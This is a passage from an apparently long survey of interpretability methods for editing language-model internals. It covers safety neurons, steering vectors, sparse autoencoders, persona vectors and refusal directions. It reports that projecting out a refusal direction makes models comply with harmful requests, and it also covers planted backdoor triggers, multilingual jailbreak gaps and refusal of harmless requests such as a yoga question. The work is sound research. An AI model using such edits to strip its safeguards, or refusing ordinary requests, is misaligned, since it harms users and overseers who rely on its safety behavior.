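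Zhao and colleagues attribute their results partly to how they chose the neurons. They compared their sets with sets chosen by a linear classifier, again with the edit always on. In Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's set led to worse answers and more refusals, but it was also more than four times as large. The sets for Llama 2 7B were closer in size, with 3,589 neurons for the classifier and 2,503 for their method. Their set blocked more attacks, but the quality scores were nearly the same, at 4.23 and 4.31. Better selection therefore seems to have made the defense stronger without making it much more specific.

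### Giving each neuron its own change

A defense can also adjust safety neurons by different amounts depending on the input. Liang, Wang and Wang (2026) did this in *Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* because language models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply when it is in a language that is rarer in their training data.

They first multiplied the activations of the English safety neurons by the same factor. This reduced harmful answers in several languages, but by very different amounts. The safety neurons for less common languages overlapped little with those for English, and the researchers suspect that amplifying the English neurons strengthens the wrong pattern in those languages.

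Their alternative changes the incoming weights of the safety neurons. Let X contain the layer's inputs for harmful requests in the other language, H its inputs for harmless requests, and D the gap between the safety neurons' current responses to X and their responses to similar requests in English. The method looks for the change in weights ΔW that minimizes

‖XΔW − D‖² + γ‖HΔW‖² + λ‖ΔW‖²

The first term reduces the gap. The second keeps the neurons' responses to harmless requests nearly the same, and the third keeps the edit small. The coefficients γ and λ set how much these two goals matter. The researchers also limit the rank of ΔW, so the added weights respond to only a few directions of the layer's input.

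This edit combines neuron and subspace targeting, since it acts only on selected neurons but sets how each one responds to a chosen subspace of their input. In Llama 3.2 1B, the share of harmful answers was about the same whether the edit used 4 directions or 512.

After the edit, Llama 3.2 3B gave harmful answers to 34 of 313 requests in Japanese, down from 79, and to 65 in Bengali, down from 110. In Hebrew, the number rose from 39 to 46. Accuracy on math problems did not change, and accuracy on general knowledge questions fell by 0.1 percentage points. Some other models lost more accuracy, such as Qwen2.5 3B, which lost 2.3 points on general knowledge. These tests do not measure whether a model has started to refuse harmless questions that sound dangerous, which was a major drawback of the always-on version of Tripwire.

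The model kept its other abilities because of how the edit changed the safety neurons, not because of which neurons it changed. When Liang and colleagues computed the edit for Llama 3.2 1B from only one of their two sets of reference prompts, the edit still acted on safety neurons, but accuracy on math problems fell from 18.6% to 0.1% and harmful answers became more common than before.

### Freezing neurons during training

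Developers can also keep safety neurons fixed while they train the rest of a model. Training a model to be more helpful often weakens its safety behavior, perhaps because helpfulness and safety depend on some of the same neurons. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) searched for a small set of components responsible for refusing harmful requests. The set they found contained 0.79% of the model's neurons (which they define more broadly than hidden MLP units) and 3.03% of its attention heads. When they excluded these components from later training for helpfulness, the model kept 96.5% of its safety.

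They used a similar search against backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that an attacker plants during training and later activates with a trigger. Ablating about 0.4% of the model's components reduced the trigger's success rate from 100% to 0.4%, and the model kept more than 99% of its general performance. A backdoor may be an unusually easy target because it is added late in training and tied to a specific trigger. The method may not work as well on a behavior that the model learned from ordinary text.

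Freezing can also serve the opposite purpose. *SafeNeuron* (2026), by Wang, Liang and colleagues, freezes the neurons that a model already uses for safety and then continues its safety training. Because these neurons cannot change, the training has to build additional safety mechanisms elsewhere in the model.

Such backups may be more necessary than the earlier estimates of hundreds or thousands of neurons suggest. A study from May 2026 found that refusal in seven models depended on single MLP neurons. This kind of dependence makes a safety behavior fragile, even if the neuron also has other functions. Spreading refusal over more neurons should make it harder to disable, but would also leave developers fewer ways to adjust it by editing only a few neurons.

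## Single directions as targets

Editing a direction changes many units at once, so a behavior can involve thousands of units and still offer a single target. For example, removing one direction is often enough to stop a chat model from refusing harmful requests. Linear mixing makes such targets possible. Suppose the activity of every unit j is a weighted sum of two variables, s and t:

rⱼ = aⱼs + bⱼt

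One unit's activity doesn't determine s, because it also depends on t. But raising s by 1 always adds the same vector a = (a₁, …, aₙ) to the activity, whatever t is. Adding a therefore changes s and leaves t unchanged. With nonlinear mixing, the vector needed to raise s can depend on t, as in the earlier example where it turned by 45 degrees between contexts.

### Finding a direction from labelled examples

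The simplest method is the difference of means introduced earlier, which computes a vector v by subtracting the average activations on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. If s and t vary independently in the examples, the effect of t averages out and v points along a. If the texts with the concept also tend to have a higher t, v includes some of b, and steering with v changes both s and t.

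A linear probe is a classifier that learns a vector w. For each token's activations h, it turns w·h into a probability p between 0 and 1, and training adjusts w to minimize

−y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

where y is 1 for tokens with the concept and 0 for the rest.

The best vector for reading a variable can be a bad one for changing it. Suppose two units encode variables s and t along a = (2, 1) and b = (1, 1), so their activities are 2s + t and s + t. The readout (1, −1) recovers s exactly, because the t terms cancel. But adding (1, −1) to the activity has the same effect as raising s by 2 and lowering t by 3. Adding (2, 1) raises s by 1 and leaves t unchanged, although as a readout it gives 5s + 3t, which mixes the two variables.

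A third method trains the vector v directly for steering. It adjusts v so that adding it to the model's activations raises the probability of responses that contain the concept.

### Sparse autoencoders

All three methods require someone to name the concept first. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from unlabelled activations, much as sparse coding learns patterns from photographs. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied to Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, an encoder computes the activation of each feature i,

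fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·x + bᵢ)

and a decoder reconstructs the model's activations as a weighted sum of feature directions dᵢ:

x̂ = b₀ + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimizes the average over many tokens of

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

As in sparse coding, the first term is the reconstruction error and the second is a penalty on activity. Including the length of dᵢ in the penalty serves the same purpose as Olshausen and Field's rescaling, since the SAE cannot lower the penalty just by making the directions longer.

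Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the residual stream halfway through the model. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, leaving around 12 million that were. Some features represent the Golden Gate Bridge, errors in code or deception. Steering with features related to deception and sycophancy changed what the model wrote, but Templeton and colleagues warn against inferring too much from the existence of such features, since a model can represent lying without lying itself.

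Because the reconstruction is imperfect, replacing x with x̂ would itself damage the model. To set a feature to a chosen value α, researchers usually compute the error x − x̂, change fᵢ to α, decode, and add the error back. The result is

x + (α − fᵢ)dᵢ

so an edit to an SAE feature is ordinary steering along dᵢ, by an amount that depends on how active the feature already is.

A feature is a single entry in the dictionary, but its direction dᵢ is usually dense over neurons, meaning that most of its coordinates are not zero. The objective contains only lengths and dot products, so the loss would stay the same if we rotated all the activations and the SAE's vectors together. Training therefore doesn't favor directions that involve few neurons, and editing one feature of a residual-stream dictionary usually changes nearly every coordinate of the stream.

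### Persona vectors

Persona vectors, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2025, apply the difference of means to character traits such as evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, emphasizes that the procedure can start from only a description of the trait in words.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses the same method for sycophancy and hallucination. The model answers questions twice, first with a system prompt that encourages the trait and then with one that simply asks it to be helpful. After filtering the answers, the researchers average the residual stream over all tokens of each answer and subtract the second average from the first to get one vector per layer. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations strengthens the trait, and subtracting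 one suppresses it. Developers can also monitor a trait by measuring how far the activations lie along its vector.

The vector depends on what the two prompts contrast. In *Steering at the Source* (2026), one prompt for the evil vector tells the model to focus on harming people, and its counterpart tells the model to be ethical and care about human wellbeing. The vector therefore contrasts explicit cruelty with explicit kindness. It may also partly reflect playing an assigned villain, which an honest but callous answer would not involve.

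In one example from *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the prompt was the start of a sentence about a man called Alex who wants revenge. With the evil vector added, the model described Alex as a psychopath who tortures people for fun, and a judge rated the text 95 out of 100 for evil and 89 for coherence. The paper concludes that steering reliably makes the model adopt an evil persona, but a novelist could have written the same passage. A high score on such a prompt shows that the vector makes the model write about evil, but it is weaker evidence about how the model would treat a user.

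Vectors that were not made for a trait may also control it. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) reports that off-the-shelf persona vectors control sycophancy about as well as steering designed for it.

A fixed vector acts on every token, even in an exam question that has nothing to do with personality, so it could easily reduce general ability. *PERSONA* (2026) avoids much of this risk by predicting a suitable strength for each input. Across three families of models, this preserved or slightly improved scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on TruthfulQA, a test of resistance to common misconceptions. However, the predicted strengths on MMLU were close to zero. The result shows that a system can learn when to leave the vectors out, but it is little evidence of how they would affect general ability if a developer applied them all the time.

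### Comparing steering methods

Most steering papers test a handful of concepts. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, another language model wrote responses that included it, and these made up half of the 144 training examples.

To test steering, they gave the model ordinary instructions and had a judge rate each response from 0 to 2 on whether it included the concept, whether it followed the instruction and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three:

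score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

Ratings of 1, 2 and 2 give a score of 1.5, and any rating of 0 gives a score of 0. A method therefore scores 0 on a response that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every sentence but doesn't address the question. Wu and colleagues chose the steering strength using half of the instructions and reported results on the other half.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, followed by finetuning. Among the methods that edit activations, only ReFT-r1, which the paper introduced, was competitive with these two. It trains a single vector both to detect the concept and to produce it. SAE features did worse than the difference of means. For detecting concepts, the difference of means was among the best methods, even though in principle a probe should be better at ignoring irrelevant variables. With only 144 examples, a probe may not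 learn which variables to ignore.

AxBench measures whether an edit can add a concept to an answer. It does not test whether an edit can remove a behavior, or how it affects answers that should not involve the concept. Users can often get a model to disregard the instructions in its prompt, and the scores do not reflect this drawback of prompting.

SAEs may have done poorly because their directions are bad for steering. Their labels might also be wrong, so that the feature labelled "baseball" was never the best one for baseball. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tested the labelling explanation in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features in Gemma 2 9B with the tags that users give to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A feature matched a tag if it was active often on posts with that tag and rarely on others. They then discarded features that scored low on a measure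 of influence over the output, kept the 50 best matches and chose a steering strength for each.

Steering with features chosen this way worked nearly as well as LoRA, a common form of finetuning, but not as well as prompting. Bad labels therefore probably explain much of the original result. But the method needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. The result also covers only the best-matching features, so it doesn't show how well a developer should expect steering to work for an arbitrary concept.

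If labels are unreliable, a feature's connections to later parts of the model may be a better guide to its effects. A preliminary note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that these connections predict which features will steer behavior. This finding agrees with the evidence from stimulating neurons in the brain.

Some useful directions may not require a dictionary. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used the output vectors of single MLP neurons in open models as steering vectors, choosing the neurons by what activated them and what they contributed to the output. These vectors steered about as well as trained ones. Steering with a neuron's output vector differs from amplifying the neuron, because the vector acts even on tokens where the neuron would be inactive. The result suggests that the model's training stores some good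 steering directions in individual neurons' output weights, although the neurons themselves may not control when the behavior occurs.

### When a label does not describe the effect

Researchers usually label a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most, then check the label by steering with the feature at one strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen, 2026) tests a range of strengths and compares single features with sets of features and with random directions.

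One feature in Gemma 2 2B was most active on statements in which the model disclaims having human feelings. Without steering, the model made such a disclaimer in 97% of 36 answers to open questions, such as what fascinated it. Subtracting the feature's direction at a strength of 200, about a quarter of the typical length of the activations, reduced disclaimers to 61%, as one would expect from its label. But the model also began to speak as "we" in every answer, compared with 6% before. The text was still fluent, with 98% of its usual variety of words. The label correctly described when the feature was active, but nobody could have predicted the switch to "we" from it.

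A feature with a similar label in Qwen3 1.7B was even less predictable. Amplifying it did not produce more disclaimers, although it should have if the feature simply produced them.

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | +500 | +1000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3% | 73% | 88% | 34% | 0% |

At +500, the model replaced many of its disclaimers with musings about thought and introspection. Most of these answers were repetitive, and only 12 of 96 passed a strict test for intact text. A common automatic check for loops and very short outputs flagged none of them. Studies that rely on such checks may underestimate how much steering damages a model's writing.

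Labels do not always fail like this. Another Qwen feature, labelled as being about humans making art, steadily increased philosophical vocabulary across almost the whole range of strengths. A search through the 50 top-ranked features found no other case of one fluent style replacing another, partly because the text had already deteriorated at the strengths where its style changed.

Researchers can steer a model along random directions to measure how much of the damage comes from the size of the push. In Qwen, pushing the activations along random directions reduced the variety of words to 65% of normal, exactly as much as an equally large push against a real feature. A researcher who compared the steered model only with an unsteered one might attribute this loss to the chosen feature.

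Testing one feature at a time can also hide side effects. At a strength of −500, suppressing any one of three related features did not damage recipes or instructions for changing a tire. When the researchers suppressed all three together, 7 of 72 answers kept the format of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. Random pushes of about the same total size had this effect in 6 of 2,400 answers, and it never happened with five other sets of three features. The model can apparently use the remaining features when it loses one, so a harmless single edit does not prove that the feature was irrelevant to other tasks.

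In *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, Liu and Deng (2026) propose reading a feature's effect directly from the weights. The encoder vector eᵢ determines when the feature is active, and the decoder vector dᵢ determines what it adds to the stream. Multiplying dᵢ by the model's final matrix gives an estimate of which tokens the feature makes more likely, without any example texts. For features that favored a coherent group of tokens, they removed each feature from the text that activated it most. Depending on the layer, the score of the feature's top token typically changed by 0.8 to 7.1, compared with 0.02 to 0.13 for other features of similar strength.

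This method predicts a feature's direct effect on the next token. It can miss the feature's indirect effects through later layers, such as changing which earlier words the model attends to.

### Does the model need single-token features?

Some SAE features respond to only one word and its variants. *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares these features to grandmother cells. They are convenient to test because there is little doubt about what each one should affect. Cho, Wu and colleagues deleted them one at a time, subtracting fᵢdᵢ wherever feature i was active, and measured the change in the corresponding word's score.

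In 178 of 208 tests, deleting these features lowered the word's score significantly more than deleting comparable features did. Each test covered one layer of one model with one kind of dictionary. The effects were often small. For ordinary nouns, which made up about half of the features, the average drop was 0.063, which lowers the odds of the word by about 6% if no other score changes. For numbers, the average drop was 0.52, which lowers the odds by about 41% under the same condition.

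These drops are much smaller than the changes Liu and Deng found, probably because Cho and colleagues averaged over every position where a feature was active, whereas Liu and Deng used the text that activated it most. A developer who wants to remove a behavior everywhere should expect an effect closer to Cho and colleagues' average.

The effect of deleting features also depends on their layer. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting features in late layers directly lowered the word's score 13 to 30 times as much as deleting them in early layers. Early deletions had little direct effect on the score but disrupted the layers that followed, so an early edit can look harmless if we check only the word it was meant to change.

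The result also depends on which dictionary supplies the direction. Cho and colleagues tested two kinds of dictionary on Gemma 3 1B. They estimated each word's rank from the activations at the edited layer, and counted how often the rank after deletion was no worse than twice the original. It met that threshold for 91% of the features from one dictionary and 68% from the other. Both dictionaries describe the same model, so the gap reflects how they were trained and which features they contain. A claim that a model depends on a feature should therefore name the dictionary.

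### Making features almost orthogonal

Another way to improve specificity is to reduce the overlap between features, as Miller and colleagues did with their penalty. To test its effect on edits, they found 12 features for men's names and swapped one name for another in 30 math word problems, for a total of 3,960 combinations. The model used the new name in 74.9% of cases with the strongest penalty and 62.2% with no penalty, and its accuracy on the problems was about the same.

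Other measures of isolation improved less. With the strongest penalty, 77.3% of the original answer's tokens remained in the same order after the swap, compared with 76.3% without a penalty. Two weaker penalties gave 74.6% and 73.0%, both lower than with no penalty. The math was also an easy test of side effects, because the answer to a word problem does not depend on the name of the person in it. It would be harder to change a feature that the calculation uses while preserving everything else.

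Because Miller and colleagues also adapted the model to the new dictionary, they partly created the targets they later edited. This may be reasonable for a developer who can retrain a model, but it does not show that the original model had such isolated features.

### Splitting, absorption and the lack of unique units

An SAE can divide one concept among several features, which researchers call feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one feature for mathematics, while a larger one has separate features for algebra and geometry. Suppressing the algebra feature would leave geometry largely untouched. Templeton and colleagues found that the rarer a concept is, the larger a dictionary has to be to include a feature for it. The researcher's choice of dictionary size therefore helps determine how broad each feature is.

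In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some of the inputs where the general one should be active. Suppose a model adds a unit vector u for every word that starts with S, and also adds a perpendicular unit vector v for "snake". The activation is then u for most S-words and u + v for "snake". A dictionary with the directions u and v reconstructs these activations exactly, but both features are active on "snake", so the sparsity penalty there is 2λ.

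Another dictionary keeps u but replaces v with (u + v)/√2. It can reconstruct "snake" with this second feature alone, at an activation of √2, so the penalty is only 1.41λ. The encoder can achieve this by computing

f₁ = max(0, u·x − v·x)

f₂ = max(0, √2 v·x)

For most S-words, f₁ is 1 and f₂ is 0, but for "snake", f₁ is 0 and f₂ is √2. Deleting the first feature therefore has no effect on "snake", even though the feature looks like a detector for words that start with S and all of its most activating texts would support that label. A safety edit could miss part of a behavior in the same way. If a dictionary had one feature for deception and another that had absorbed deception about money, deleting the first would leave financial lies intact.

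Both dictionaries in this example reconstruct the activations perfectly, but the one that hides part of the general concept has the lower loss. Low loss is therefore not evidence that an SAE has found the units the model uses. Miller and colleagues also cite two results from 2025. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points often learn substantially different features. Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the features of the first and could rebuild them from a smaller set, so the original features could be broken down further.

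Interpretability scores don't show which dictionary is right either. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Korznikov and colleagues in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. A particular SAE direction can still be a useful target, but the evidence has to come from editing it, because its presence in a dictionary is only weak evidence.

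Anthropic's interpretability team, which did much of the early work on SAEs, no longer has the complete decomposition of models as its main goal. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, published on December 3, Lindsey (2026) says the team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so developers may miss problems if they only read what a model writes. The team therefore wants to monitor activations directly and investigate the causes of specific cases of misbehavior. Finding a direction suitable for monitoring is easier than finding one suitable for editing, because the direction only has to be readable and other behavior can depend on it too.

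This is one laboratory's view of where its effort will produce results, but Google DeepMind's team described a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

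## Behaviors that may need several directions

Refusal is the best-studied case of a behavior that seems to depend on one direction. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, they found a difference between the mean activations on harmful and harmless requests that could be used to increase or reduce refusal. Adding this direction made the model refuse harmless requests. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Projecting the direction out made the model much less likely to refuse harmful requests.

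Adding the vector shows that more activity along one direction is enough to cause refusal. Projecting it out shows that refusal normally depends on activity along that direction. Neither edit rules out other directions with the same properties.

The effect of projection also depended on context in some models. After projection, Llama 2 7B complied with 79.9% of a standard set of harmful requests when it had no system prompt (standing instructions placed before the conversation), but with only 22.6% when it had its default system prompt, which includes safety guidelines. Qwen 7B complied with 74.8% without a system prompt and 79.2% with its default one. The wording of the prompts did not fully explain the gap, so Arditi and colleagues suspect that the two model families respond differently to system prompts in general.

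### Cones of directions

In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) trained directions instead of computing them as a difference of means. They optimized each direction to induce and suppress refusal while leaving answers to harmless requests unchanged. Projecting out the trained direction lowered TruthfulQA scores by about 40% less on average than projecting out the difference of means. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the score fell from 61.1 to 56.7 with the trained direction and to 52.8 with the difference of means. Two directions can therefore both control refusal but differ in how much they affect other behavior.

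They then looked for whole regions of such directions. If b₁ to b_N are perpendicular unit vectors, the cone they define contains every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N

in which no λ is negative and at least one is positive. Unlike a subspace, a cone does not contain b₁ − b₂. In every model they tested, Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions whose directions controlled refusal, although the weakest directions got worse as they added dimensions. Larger models in the Qwen 2.5 family supported cones with more dimensions, perhaps because their residual streams are wider.

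Finding several directions that can each be used to change a behavior does not prove that the model needs several. Suppose a model refuses whenever x₁ + x₂ is above 1.5, and its activity (x₁, x₂) is (1, 1) for harmful requests and (0, 0) for harmless ones. The table shows the effect of adding a vector of length 2 along each direction to the activity for a harmless request, and of projecting that direction out of the activity for a harmful one.

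| Direction | Harmless request, vector added | Harmful request, direction projected out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 0) | Sum 2, refuses | Sum 1, answers |
| (0, 1) | Sum 2, refuses | Sum 1, answers |
| (0.71, 0.71) | Sum 2.8, refuses | Sum 0, answers |
| (0.71, −0.71) | Sum 0, answers | Sum 2, refuses |

Every direction between the two axes passes both tests, so this model has a two-dimensional refusal cone. But refusal depends only on the sum of the two coordinates, and projecting out the direction (0.71, 0.71) removes that sum completely.

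Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that act through separate mechanisms. They call two directions representationally independent if projecting out one does not change how closely the activations align with the other in any layer. Perpendicular directions may not meet this condition, because later layers respond to the first edit and may change the activity along the second direction. They found several directions that did meet it, although each new one tended to be less effective. In Gemma 2 2B, projecting out four of them together suppressed refusal more than projecting out the difference of means.

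Independence does not settle the question either. If separate parts of a model set x₁ and x₂ in the example, neither would affect the other. Removing both would lower the sum more than removing one, but the model would still base its decision on a single sum.

A better sign of separate mechanisms is that different directions worked for different requests. In Gemma 2 2B, trying a few directions from the cone on each request and keeping the best result worked better than making the same number of attempts with one direction and random variation in the text. This advantage disappeared with many attempts. All the directions were trained toward the same target responses, which may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

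### Judging harm and refusing

Some of these directions might belong to different stages of the same process. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) summarizes a 2025 study by Jiachen Zhao and colleagues that found a direction for harmfulness at the user's instruction and a separate direction for refusal at the tokens that follow it. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

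If a model's judgment of harm feeds into its decision to refuse, changing the direction for either one could change whether the model refuses, so one direction would be enough. The two changes could still have different side effects, because other behavior, such as warning a user about a danger, might also depend on the judgment of harm.

A direction that separates harmful from harmless instructions may also reflect something superficial. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined such a direction in 75 pretraining runs and found that in 71 of them, the last token of an instruction explained how far its activations lay along the direction. After a correction for the last token, the remaining differences between prompts were about as consistent across identically trained models as those for the refusal direction. The direction therefore contains some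 other reproducible signal, but that signal may not be harmfulness.

### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are not harmful, for example because a question is missing information or requires an ability they lack. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between two directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, or an angle of 53 to 66 degrees. Some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Directions for safety and content rules were more similar to one another than to those for missing information or abilities.

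Adding any of these directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. At the strengths reported for Gemma, each of the 11 directions made it refuse 92% to 100% of the requests it should refuse and 93% to 100% of those it should answer. Even very different directions will look the same once a model refuses almost everything, so the results at lower strengths are more informative. Both kinds of refusal also rose together at those strengths, although directions for missing information or abilities took effect more gradually.

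The directions did change how the model refused. A direction derived from questions that treat the model as human made it emphasize that it is not human, while a direction derived from incomplete requests made it briefly express confusion.

Projecting out directions produced larger differences. When Joad and colleagues projected out a general safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests in categories unrelated to safety. On a test set of refused requests, projecting out the direction for a single kind of refusal reversed 0% to 14% of Gemma's refusals, while projecting out a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds reversed 81%.

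A shared component would explain both results. Suppose the activity for refusal of kind i is c + dᵢ, where c is common to all kinds and dᵢ is specific to kind i. Suppose also that c and all the dᵢ are mutually perpendicular and equally long. The directions for any two kinds then have a cosine similarity of 0.5. Adding any of these directions increases c, so they all cause refusal. Projecting out the direction for one kind removes all of c from refusals of that kind but only half of it from the others. Projecting out the average of all 11 directions removes c completely from every kind.

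However, the general safety direction reversed only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals on the mixed test set, which is surprisingly low if the direction largely eliminates safety refusals. Still, the sparse autoencoder features that Joad and colleagues examined also suggest a shared component. A small core of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, while many others were specific to one or a few kinds.

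### Measuring steering dimensionality

An October 2026 study tests directly how many directions are enough. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, define steering dimensionality as the smallest number of directions that can reliably both induce and suppress a behavior. For a subspace with k directions, they measure two scores:

S_add(k) = the share of responses that are coherent and show the behavior after steering

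S_abl(k) = the share of responses that are coherent and no longer show the behavior after projection

If a behavior has dimensionality t, both scores should improve, or at least not fall, as k rises to t, and then level off. They have to level off at values that show reliable control, since a method that never works also gives a flat curve.

Wang and colleagues compared two kinds of refusal in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 3B. In safety refusal, the model declines a harmful request because of its training. What they call refusal in general contexts includes cases where an instruction tells the model to refuse everything, even a question about nuclear fusion. To find directions for safety refusal, they compared activations on harmful and harmless requests. For general refusal, they compared refusing and helpful responses to the same question. They used 200 pairs for each kind and extracted subspaces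 of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions with three methods.

They tested steering on 50 harmless questions. For projection, they used four sets of 50 prompts: harmful requests alone, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse harmful requests, harmful requests with an instruction to refuse everything, and harmless questions with an instruction to refuse everything. They sampled three responses to each prompt.

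One direction was enough for safety refusal in both models. Adding it induced refusal nearly as well as using more directions, and projecting it out suppressed refusals of harmful requests, even when the model was instructed to refuse them. All three extraction methods produced effective directions in Qwen, but principal component analysis did not in Llama. This method subtracts the average difference between the pairs before looking for variation, so it can miss a change that is nearly the same in every pair.

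Even five directions did not reliably control general refusal. In Llama, one method's ability to induce refusal leveled off at about three directions, but projection failed on all four sets of prompts. In Qwen, projection reduced refusal but made many responses incoherent, so the subspace probably included activity that the model needs for other purposes. The directions for safety refusal did little to suppress instructed refusal.

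This does not prove that general refusal has a dimensionality above five. Finding one direction that works proves that one is enough, but a search may fail because it looked for the wrong directions. Wang and colleagues found the general directions from completed responses, while the test prompts contained an instruction that the model could attend to at every token. Directions found from completed refusals may not be the ones through which an instruction causes refusal. The comparison also changed both the kind of refusal and the method for finding directions, so either could explain the difference.

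A subspace can help researchers find a better single direction to edit. Miao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EmoRSS*, tried to reduce unnecessary refusals of harmless but emotional requests. In one test, they compared a refusal direction with its projection onto a subspace spanned by related sparse autoencoder features. Subtracting the original direction from Llama 3.1 8B's activations lowered its refusal rate on harmless requests from 17.2% to 6.3%, and subtracting the projection lowered it to 3.9%. The projection is also a single vector, so its better result does not show that the edit needs several dimensions. Random directions also lowered the rate, to 11.5%, so part of the improvement was not specific to refusal.

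### Features that lie on a circle

Some variables more clearly need more than one dimension. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) gives a test for whether a multidimensional feature breaks down into simpler ones. A feature is reducible if, after a rotation and a shift, its coordinates split into two groups that either vary independently or are never active together. Latitude and longitude are an example of the first case if they vary independently, and dog breeds are an example of the second. A feature that does not split in either way is irreducible.

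Days of the week are their main example of an irreducible feature. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the seven days lie in order around a circle. If we number the days from Monday = 0, an idealized version places day k at

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

The two coordinates are not independent, since a first coordinate of 1 forces the second to be 0.

No fixed vector can move every day forward by one. Monday is at (1, 0) and Tuesday at (0.62, 0.78), so the step between them is (−0.38, 0.78). Adding this step to Thursday, at (−0.90, 0.43), gives (−1.28, 1.22). That point lies well outside the circle, and its angle is still closest to Thursday's. The correct edit is a rotation,

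(x, y) → (0.62x − 0.78y, 0.78x + 0.62y)

which uses both coordinates and moves each day by a different vector.

Projecting out one direction also fails to erase the day. Without the first coordinate, the second still has a different value for each day from Monday to Sunday (0, 0.78, 0.97, 0.43, −0.43, −0.97 and −0.78). To erase the day completely, we have to project out the whole plane.

To test whether models use the circle, Engels and colleagues asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. The researchers replaced the starting day's position on the circle with another day's and fixed the rest of the activation at its average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation. GPT-2 also has a circle but answered only 8 of the 49 questions correctly, so a model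 can represent days this way without being able to calculate with them.

### Whether the space between the days means anything

Engels and colleagues found some evidence that points on the circle between Monday and Tuesday represent times between them, since "very early" moved a day's activation slightly toward the day before and "very late" moved it slightly toward the day after. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this in more detail and concluded that the model represents seven separate states that happen to lie on a circle.

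Moving activations in equal steps around the circle of weekdays, early in Llama 3.1 8B, changed the model's output little near each day and quickly in between. Clock times shifted activations by at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighboring days, and phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused similar shifts. Moving a day's activation halfway to its neighbor's changed the model's predicted time for an event by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a different direction that separates early from late times changed it by one to two hours.

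When a prompt was ambiguous about whether a flight left on Monday or Tuesday, the activation usually stayed near one of the two days' angles and moved toward the center of the circle, rather than taking an angle between the two days.

An earlier 2026 study by Wurgaft and colleagues found that moving around the circle changes a model's behavior smoothly. Gupta and colleagues found the same when they edited a late layer, close to the output, but not when they edited an early one. A smooth change in output is therefore weak evidence of a continuous variable. But days are discrete, so Gupta and colleagues' result may not apply to curved representations of quantities such as color.

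The seven states still span at least two dimensions, but to change Monday to Thursday, a developer can add the difference between the two days' averages and ignore the path around the circle. The shape also doesn't show how the model calculates. A 2026 study by Feucht and colleagues, cited by Gupta and colleagues, reports that Llama uses ordinary base-10 addition for questions about days and months. This is compatible with the earlier interventions if the circle represents the starting day and another mechanism does the addition.

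### Edits that use a pathway the model does not

An edit along a direction can also change behavior through a pathway that the model does not normally use. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, illustrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output y through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 2h₂ + h₃

The third unit carries the signal. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output, so it is output-null. The second could affect the output but is always 0.

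Researchers often test a direction by patching, which replaces the activity along it with the value from another input. If v is a unit vector and h′ is the activity for the other input, the edit is

h ← h + (v·h′ − v·h)v

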